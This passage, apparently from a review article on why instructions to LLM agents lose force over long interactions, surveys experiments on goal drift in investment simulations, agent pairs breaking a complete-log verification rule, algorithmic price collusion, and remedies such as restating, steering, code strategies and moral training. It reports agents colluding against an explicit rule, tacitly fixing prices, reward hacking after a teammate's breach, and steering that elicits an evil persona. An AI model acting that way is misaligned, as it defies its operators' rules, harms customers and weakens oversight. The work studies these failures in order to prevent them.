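The scores in the middle column overstate how much the models disregarded their instructions. Menon and colleagues score everything the agent holds, so if all the money is invested, the score is the share in the wrong stocks. Suppose GPT-4o mini leaves $30 million in the wrong stocks, and its successor invests $1 million correctly each quarter but sells nothing. After ten quarters, $30 million of the $40 million is still in the wrong stocks, and the score is 0.75. Most of the models similarly followed part of the instruction. They put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old ones, although the prompt told them to reconsider existing investments.

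Inherited drift also depends on the record and the task. The models that took over after pressure all continued from the same GPT-4o mini record. In a simulated emergency room, where the prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones regardless of their condition, only Qwen3 still drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure.

Goal reversal is the most direct of these tests, because it changes the instruction after the record has formed. The new goal replaced the old one at the top of the conversation without any announcement. It had almost no direct effect on Qwen3 or on Claude without reasoning. The text of the old profit goal was gone, but the goal still influenced them through the record it had produced. With reasoning, Claude often noticed the mismatch between the new goal and the record, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the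 complete opposite of my mandate". The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of changing the goal, because the pressure also reversed and the emails now contained arguments for profit.

A model's general tendency to follow system prompts did not predict these results well. When a user message openly contradicted the system prompt, both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3 did so next most often, even though it tended to inherit drift. Gemini usually followed the user message, yet it reliably adopted the new goal after a reversal.

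### A rule that pairs of agents stopped following

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests a prohibition in a joint task. In each episode, two agents check separate pieces of Python code for bugs, send each other two messages apiece, and then accept or reject each other's work. The rule forbids a verdict based on anything less than the partner's complete log. But messages are limited to 200 characters and the logs run from 2,000 to 24,000, so an agent can obey the rule only by rejecting. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the partner's work was correct, and accepting usually earns more. The agents receive the rule again in every episode and keep the full record.

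Pairs that never received rewards never both accepted. With rewards, many pairs came to do so, which Cahyono calls collusion. Cahyono saved 15 records per model at the second joint acceptance, then resumed each one under different conditions, mostly for five more episodes. The table shows the percentage of these later episodes in which both agents accepted:

| Change to the saved record or the rewards | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
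|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards continue | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Rewards stop without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Rewards stop and agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the breach | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Rewards stop, past chat deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Rewards stop, private reflections deleted | 66 | 100 | 90 |
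| Rewards stop, reasons for verdicts deleted | 26 | 99 | 100 |
| Rewards stop, all memory deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For DeepSeek and Gemini, history clearly overrode an instruction. The original rule required rejection and appeared in every episode. Fresh agents accepted 99 to 100% of the time when a different rule let them rely on a summary, so the original rule greatly reduced acceptance at the start. After the rewards stopped without notice, both agents accepted in every episode. Removing the rule could not have raised acceptance further, so it no longer affected their verdicts. GPT-6-Luna accepted less consistently, and the rule may still have had some effect on its verdicts.

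Deleting all memory immediately restored obedience, even though the rule and its position were unchanged. GPT-6-Luna's behavior depended on the chat and the reasons given for earlier verdicts, while DeepSeek kept accepting when any one part of the record was missing.

The record gave agents a pattern to copy, and it also showed them that following the rule brought official criticism and a lower reward. After an agent rejected correct work, the program told it that its verdict was wrong. One Gemini agent wrote that "strict adherence led to failure". The agents may have concluded that the experimenters did not really mean the rule.

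A small test with five GPT-6-Luna records supports this explanation. After the rewards stopped, agents that could see only the last two episodes never both accepted, even though their window at first included a joint acceptance. Agents that could see the last five episodes both accepted 24% of the time over the next five episodes and never in the five after that. With the full record, the rate stayed at 72%. The agents apparently needed to see that accepting had once earned rewards, because the shorter windows should have been enough if they were just copying their latest moves.

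### Late notices and new partners

The notice that rewards had stopped came late in the interaction, when the early rule had already lost most or all of its effect, so the notice's failure is a separate matter from the loss of the rule. The notice also contained no order to start rejecting. An agent could read the news that rewards were over and the verification protocol was unchanged as permission to continue as before.

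Text added late in the record could change behaviour in other cases. Cahyono cut some records off before the first joint acceptance, then told the agents that a summary was now sufficient. These records were mostly rejections, but the agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts. The new rule allowed what the rewards already favoured, so it could change behaviour more easily than a reminder of the old rule.

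Another late notice told colluding agents that they could now send complete logs. Cahyono then planted faulty work, and the agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. They had stopped obeying a rule they could satisfy only by rejecting all work, but they were still trying to judge the work correctly.

Replacing one partner separates the effect of the rule from that of the interaction record, because both agents then read the same rule but only one has the record of earlier episodes. With the rewards stopped, the remaining agent accepted in 73% of its verdicts when it was GPT-6-Luna, 99% when it was DeepSeek and 56% when it was Gemini. The newcomer never accepted. GPT-6-Luna's rate was still 73% when it was told that its partner was new.

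If the rewards continued, the newcomers soon learned to accept as well. The table shows how often a pair reached two more joint acceptances within five episodes:

| Model | One experienced agent and one newcomer | Two newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Joint acceptance also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer used a different model. All these rates come from pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, so they may overstate how persistent the behaviour is in general.

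An agent may break a rule without any record of having broken it before. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 94% of coding agents broke an explicit rule after seeing a teammate's breach being accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, however, always obeyed the rule.

### Small differences in wording over 300 periods

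Pricing experiments run for longer and have a similar structure to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the market that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used, each of two sellers sets a price every period. Leaving aside changes of currency unit, a unit costs 1 to make, and the first seller's sales at prices p₁ and p₂ are

> q₁ = 100 × exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

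At a price of about 1.47, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. This is the competitive price. At about 1.93, the monopoly price, their joint profit is highest. The formula gives these profits per period:

| | Other seller charges 1.47 | Other seller charges 1.93 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.47** | 22 each | seller 37, other 12 |
| **Seller charges 1.93** | seller 12, other 37 | 34 each |

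Fish and colleagues told all their agents that the top priority was long-run profit. In one version of the prompt, they repeated this and added that the agent should avoid actions that undermine profitability. In the other, they suggested trying risky or aggressive strategies and mentioned that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. They ran 21 games of 300 periods with each version, using GPT-4, and averaged the prices over the last 50 periods.

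Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the one that repeated the profit goal led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price. The extra information about sales does not explain the difference, because agents without it also said, when asked, that lower prices sell more. In a later test with the newer GPT-5.2, prices again rose above the competitive level.

The prompt repeated the wording in every period, along with the last 100 periods of prices and the agent's own plans. By period 251, the opening rounds had long since dropped out of this history. They could still have caused the price gap indirectly, through later prices and plans.

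Two further analyses suggest that both routes matter. After period 100, agents with the repeated profit goal reacted more strongly to their competitor. When the competitor lowered its price by 10 cents, they lowered theirs by about 1 cent in the next period, while agents with the other wording lowered theirs by about 0.2 cents. The two groups therefore responded differently to similar changes in the record, though they also had different plans.

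In the other analysis, a fixed-history test of those plans, Fish and colleagues reset games to an early period and replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised the next price by 0.039 on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. They also erased the agent's other notes, so the sentence was not the only change. Swapping the two wordings at period 250, while leaving the prices and plans intact, would show how much direct effect the wording still had.

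The time horizon in the prompt can also have a lasting effect on prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues told some agents to value future profits and others to consider only the current period. With a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, pairs of patient agents settled on prices 22% above the competitive level after an average of 195 periods, while short-sighted pairs settled at about the competitive level.

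### Written bans on collusion

Keppo and colleagues also tested a simple instruction to avoid collusion, which did not say how. They used GPT-5-mini and ran each combination five times for up to 1,000 periods. Prices are relative to the competitive level:

| Pair | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | +57% | −29% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +36% | −28% |
| Two short-sighted agents | −29% | −30% |
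| One agent with less market data | +42% | −2% |

The ban worked for the patient agents, and their prices took an average of 294 periods to settle, so the effect outlasted the opening rounds. The agents may even have followed the ban too closely. Their prices were so far below the competitive level that either seller could have earned more by raising its own price, so they were neglecting the profit goal in the same prompt.

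A much smaller model reacted differently. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in a market with the same competitive price. The profit gain in the table measures how far profits rose above the competitive level:

| Instruction | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
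| Maximize profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with Wikipedia's definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |

The ban raised the average price but lowered profits. If both sellers had charged 1.90, they would have captured over 99% of the possible gain from collusion under the demand formula above, so their prices must have differed from each other or varied over time. For example, if one seller charges 1.50 and the other 2.30, the average price is still 1.90, but 96% of sales are at the lower price and the sellers capture only about 11% of the gain. The ban may have disrupted coordination without teaching the model to price competitively, although the average price alone would suggest that it backfired.

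Cahyono describes an earlier study of competing firms in which a ban in the prompt was unreliable but an enforced ban worked. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, however, Anto and Vazquez found that enforcement did not work on every model. A veto moved Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, but GPT-5.4 mini stayed above it whether the oversight was logging, requests for revision or vetoes.

Bojja and E (2026), in *Learning to Behave*, tested norms in a repeated Stackelberg duopoly, a market of two firms in which one moves first and the other responds. Without norms or enforcement, their two Gemini 2.5 agents behaved predatorily at a rate of about 13%. Norms in the prompt had little effect by themselves, and Bojja and E call them "cheap talk". Adding probabilistic enforcement increased compliance.

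The starting rate of predation was only 13%, so even a perfect norm could have lowered it by no more than 13 percentage points, and a modest effect would have been easy to miss. Bojja and E also report that behaviour settled early and then persisted. If so, an instruction has to change the first few moves to have much influence later. This would fit the lasting differences in behaviour under Fish and colleagues' two wordings, which gave the agents different ideas about how to earn money. It would also explain why a norm that failed at the start had no effect later.

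### Lost, lasting or never effective

An instruction can be lost only if it worked in the first place, so its early effect matters as much as its late one:

| Instruction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on complete logs (DeepSeek, Gemini 3.1) | Decisive for fresh agents, no effect after joint acceptances | Lost |
| New emissions goal after 15 quarters of profit-seeking (Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning) | Almost no effect, while the deleted profit goal persisted | New goal overridden on arrival, old goal lasting through the record |
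| Profit goal under pressure (newer models) | Agents followed it for 30 quarters | Lasting |
| Ban on collusion (GPT-5-mini) | Large effect once prices had settled | Lasting |
| Two wordings of the profit goal (GPT-4) | Large price gap after 250 periods | Lasting, directly or through the record |
| Norms in the Stackelberg market (Gemini 2.5) | Little effect from the start | Probably never worked |
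| Weakly worded goal (2024 models) | Large drift, but against a strongly worded baseline | Unclear |

In the first two rows, the agents' own records already contained many choices that conflicted with the instruction, whereas in the experiments with lasting effects the agents mostly built up records that agreed with it. Menon and colleagues' takeover experiments come closest to testing this difference, because several models that had kept to the goal for 30 quarters while working from their own record departed from it when they inherited a bad record.

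## Ways to keep an instruction in force, and when it should yield

The right remedy depends on what is weakening the instruction. Researchers have tested several for each cause:

| Cause | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Other text dilutes the instruction | Restating it, shortening the history window, raising its share of attention, steering the model's hidden states |
| The agent copies its own earlier moves | Reasoning before each move, fixing the strategy in code before play |
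| The record or other messages give reasons to depart from the instruction | Stronger goal wording, forward-looking training, training a moral disposition |

### Restating an instruction and steering the model

The simplest way to keep an instruction in force is to restate it, and software makers already do this. In April 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI gained a command that keeps it working until it judges that it has reached a goal or used up its budget. According to Willison (2026), the feature relies mainly on prompts that the software automatically inserts at the end of a turn.

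*DIAL* includes a direct comparison between stating an instruction once and restating it. The experimenters had Gemma-2-9B, an older open model from Google, answer ten requests in a row while expressing a set concept. Every reply stayed in the conversation. Two other models scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept:

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
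| Prompt stated once | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Steering, no prompt | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Prompt restated every turn | – | – | 1.27 |
| Prompt restated every turn, with steering | – | – | 1.62 |

By turn 10, the prompt stated once had almost no effect, with a score close to the 0.16 measured without a prompt or steering. Most of the effect disappeared after a single reply, which is too fast for dilution alone to explain. The model may have treated an instruction in the first message as applying only to the first request. Restating the instruction kept the score at turn 10 close to that of a fresh instruction.

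Restating adds words that compete for attention with everything else in the context. Steering leaves the text alone and changes the model's hidden state. A small added network, called an adapter, does this at one layer. At every token, it reads the instruction and the 16 most recent hidden states, and calculates a direction u and a threshold τ. If the current hidden state h already reaches far enough in that direction, the adapter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it pushes h up to the threshold:

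> h′ = h + max(0, τ − u·h) × u

It then adjusts the length of the result. The adapter never reads more than 16 recent states, so a long conversation does not reduce the instruction's share of its attention. With equal attention weights, a 20-token instruction would always have 20/36, or 56%, of that attention. But the rest of the network still reads the whole conversation, and the effect of steering also fell by more than half over the ten turns.

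The experimenters conclude that steering preserves a concept better than a prompt alone, whether the prompt appears once or every turn. But steering acts on every token, so the fairer comparison is with the prompt restated every turn, which did much better at turn 10 than steering without a prompt. This gap narrowed with more training, in which the experimenters put unrelated earlier turns before half the training requests. Steering then kept an overall score of 1.33 to 1.49 throughout the conversation, while the restated prompt scored 1.34 at turn 10. The overall score also counts fluency and whether the reply answers the request.

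The adapter learns to imitate classifier-free guidance. For an adherence level α, the target is

> guided probability ∝ (probability without instruction)^(1−α) × (probability with instruction)^α

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 50% without its instruction and 80% with it. Guidance with α = 2 raises the 80% to 94%. If history has overridden the instruction, the probabilities with and without it are equal, and guidance has no effect at any α. Guidance applied in round 200 can therefore strengthen a weakened instruction but can't restore one that no longer has any direct effect. A trained adapter might be able to, because it learned from short exchanges in which the instruction still worked.

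Steering seems to suit personas better than strategy rules. On a benchmark of checkable instructions, Gemma followed 73% of the instructions about a whole reply, such as its format, with the strongest steering and no prompt, compared with 81% with an ordinary prompt. For instructions about particular words or positions, the figures were 49% and 79%. The experimenters did not test games, but tit-for-tat also requires a particular move after a particular event, so steering might keep an agent generous without making it follow the rule.

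Strong steering can also make a model's replies less coherent. In persona tests, adding the strongest steering to an ordinary prompt lowered Gemma's coherence score from 84 to 68 out of 100. Steering can also make a model follow an instruction it would rightly refuse. Phi-4-14B, an open model from Microsoft, scored 0 out of 100 for expressing an evil persona when prompted to adopt one, and 24 when steered without the prompt.

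The test of restating the instruction was also easy, because most earlier replies had presumably followed it. In Cahyono's bug-checking task, the agents received the rule again in every episode, but pairs with a record of breaking it mostly kept breaking it.

### Writing the strategy before play

An agent can't lose track of its instruction during a game if it no longer reads the instruction. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma in plain language. The prompt called for an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude. GPT-4o then turned every strategy into a Python program, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs. This is how often GPT-4o's strategies cooperated:

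| Attitude | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Cooperative | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| Neutral | 42% | 99% | 99% |

The program applies the same rule in round 1,000 as in round 1, and it repeats its own earlier moves only if it is coded to do so. A user can also read the program before play and reject it.

The cooperative strategies cooperated in only 37% of rounds against aggressive ones. If a language model had chosen each move, a drop this large might mean that history had overridden the instruction. But these strategies are written in code, and most of them open with cooperation and then play something close to tit-for-tat, so when they defect, they are following the rule written at the start.

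This method does not guarantee that the strategy fits the instruction. Willis and colleagues checked that aggressive strategies defected more often on average, but could not guarantee it for every one. The neutral strategies played almost exactly like the cooperative ones, perhaps because the models tend towards cooperation. If a model misinterprets the attitude when it writes the strategy, the mistake stays in the program for the whole match.

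It also removes the chance to reconsider, so a program that treats an accidental defection as deliberate will make that mistake every time. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of flipping. Pairs of Claude's cooperative strategies earned 2.07 points per round in these matches instead of 2.99, because accidental defections set off long runs of mutual defection.

Code also makes a nearly complete fixed-history test possible. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had newer models write strategies for group games under collective or selfish instructions. They then ran each program on every possible record of its opponents' play in a game with four players and seven rounds. Between zero and three opponents can cooperate in each round, so there are 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁶ = 5,461 such records. Average cooperation in the public goods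 game was:

| Model | Collective instruction | Selfish instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |

The opponents' moves were the same for both instructions, so those moves can't explain the gaps. The programs' own earlier moves could still differ, which means the gaps are not pure direct effects. The averages also mostly reflect the last round, because 4,096 of the 5,461 records come just before it.

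A program can follow its instruction and still do badly. In another of the games, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, that recovers only if enough of them show restraint. Groups of four did well with Gemini's programs, but groups of 64 reached only 50% on a scale from the worst possible total to the best, even when every program came from a collective instruction.

### Training the disposition into the model

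Training can build the behaviour into the model, so that it doesn't depend on text in the prompt. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with Gemma2-2b, a very small open model. The model played the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, mainly against tit-for-tat, and saw only the previous round. Over 1,000 training steps, reinforcement learning adjusted the model to make rewarded choices more likely.

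The experimenters compared four rewards. One was the agent's own points, and another, the utilitarian reward, was both players' points added together. The third enforced the norm "do not defect against a cooperator" by deducting 3 whenever the agent defected after its partner had cooperated. The last combined the agent's points with that penalty. From these definitions, one can work out how much more the agent gains in the current round by cooperating than by defecting:

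| Reward | Partner cooperated last round | Partner defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | −1 | −1 |
| Both players' points | +2 | +2 |
| Norm | +3 | 0 |
| Own points and norm | +2 | −1 |

These figures don't depend on what the partner does in the current round. The utilitarian reward favours cooperation after any history, while the combined reward favours tit-for-tat.

The trained models behaved much as one would predict from the table. The agent rewarded with its own points learned to defect. The agent trained on the norm almost stopped defecting against cooperators, and the one trained on the utilitarian reward learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat. Tennant and colleagues had asked in every training prompt which action would earn the highest score, so the moral rewards taught the model to act against the goal in its prompt. They also trained some agents for 500 steps on points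 and then 500 on a moral reward. In later tests, these agents played much like those trained only on the moral reward.

The experimenters tested the models in four other two-player games, with a random partner and new names for the moves, to see whether the behaviour carried over. The models trained on the norm almost never defected against a partner that had just cooperated, and mostly defected against one that had just defected. The utilitarian models cooperated almost regardless of their partner's last move or the payoffs. This hurt them most in a game where both players do best by defecting, so they had learned to cooperate rather than to maximize the joint total.

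The behaviour also depended partly on the moves' names. When the experimenters kept the names used in training but swapped their meanings, the models' play changed. Anyone relying on such training would have to check that the model responds to what a move does rather than to its name.

Tennant and colleagues' tests lasted only five moves each and gave the model at most one earlier round to consider, so they don't show whether a trained disposition would persist through 80 rounds of defection. Liu and colleagues' forward-looking training did keep cooperation high with an 80-round record, but only among copies of the trained model.

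### When history should win

An agent should not always keep following its instruction, though these remedies all assume it should. Against a partner that always defects, an agent that always cooperates earns nothing while its partner earns 5 points a round, or 2,500 over 500 rounds, and the gap grows for as long as the game continues. A tit-for-tat agent can never finish more than 5 points behind, because a partner that has exploited it once must cooperate while the agent defects before exploiting it again.

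A prompt may also be wrong about the partner. Suppose its author is 95% sure that the partner cooperates in 95% of rounds, and thinks that otherwise it cooperates in only 10%. If the rounds are independent, one defection should lower the author's confidence from 95% to about 51%, and a second to about 6%. An agent that still trusts its partner after ten defections is acting on a belief that the author would have abandoned.

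Models do not make such corrections reliably. In a small exploratory experiment from 2026, system prompts misdescribed the user, for example as a child when the messages were about an adult's finances. Llama 3.3 70B ran through 16 scenarios once each and adapted little or not at all. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed only seven of them. It sometimes noted in its reasoning that the user was an adult but still replied as if to a child. It adapted most clearly when the prompt was wrong about the user's expertise, but users in those scenarios generally asked for more advanced information, so it may only have been answering their requests.

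The results are only suggestive. Other models played the user and scored the conversations, and they often confused hints about the user's identity with explicit requests for a different style. Telling Llama to adapt to the user's needs lowered its average score from 5 to 4.25, but the drop could easily be chance, because each scenario was run only once and the scoring was unreliable.

The child example also combines a factual claim with an order. The messages can show that the user isn't a child, but not whether the operator still wants simple language. In a game, "your partner is friendly, so cooperate" has the same problem. Once the partner has defected five times, the claim is false, and the agent has to guess whether the order still applies.

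### Conditional instructions and prohibitions

An instruction should depend on the partner's conduct if that conduct is part of the reason for the instruction. People usually want an agent to be generous because generosity can start or maintain cooperation, so the reason no longer applies if the partner never reciprocates. A ban on price fixing should hold even if another seller has given the agent good reason to trust it by keeping a promise to hold prices high for fifty rounds, because the ban protects customers, who are not players in the game.

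An instruction's grammar does not determine its type. For example, the norm that Tennant and colleagues used is phrased as a prohibition but applies only after the partner has cooperated.

Prohibitions can rest on mistaken assumptions too, but only the person who set the rule should change it. An agent that finds a rule impossible or harmful can report the problem and keep following the rule in the meantime. In Cahyono's experiment, even agents with a record of rejections quickly adopted a new rule that allowed acceptance. The operator could therefore have relaxed the original rule openly, without relying on the agents to reinterpret it.

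A conditional instruction should state exactly what changes the agent's behaviour and what changes it back. The benevolent persona that Tirapongprasert and colleagues gave Gemma did neither, because it didn't specify how many defections counted as exploitation or when to forgive them. An invented alternative for the game with moves A (cooperate) and B (defect) is:

> Choose A in rounds 1 and 2. From round 3 on, choose B if your partner chose B in both of the last two rounds, and otherwise choose A. Do not change this rule because of your own earlier moves.

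Against a constant defector, this rule scores only 2 points less than always defecting, however long the game lasts. It also tolerates accidental defections. If each move has a 10% chance of flipping, a partner that always means to cooperate will appear to defect twice in a row only 1% of the time. A rule that retaliates against any defection in the last three rounds would retaliate against this partner 27% of the time.

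However, a partner that defects in every second round never triggers the rule, and averages 4 points a round to the agent's 1.5. Adding "or in at least four of the last ten rounds" to the rule would make the agent defect from round 9 on. The agent could check this condition only if its history window showed at least ten rounds.

A prohibition should instead rule out the reasons that the record is likely to offer:

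> Do not agree on prices with the other seller. This applies in every round, whatever the other seller has done and whatever it costs you in profit. If earlier prices in the record broke this rule, do not continue them.

In Arike and colleagues' fund simulation, explicitly telling agents to ignore the competing goal nearly eliminated drift, which gives some support to this kind of wording. The last sentence is meant to discourage the agent from inferring what to do next from its own record.

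Neither invented wording has been tested in an experiment, and the two would need different tests. For the conditional rule, an experimenter would compare records in which the partner has defected twice in a row with records in which it has not, and the agent's move should differ between them. For the ban, the experimenter would vary the other seller's conduct and the profit at stake, and the agent should refuse to fix prices every time.
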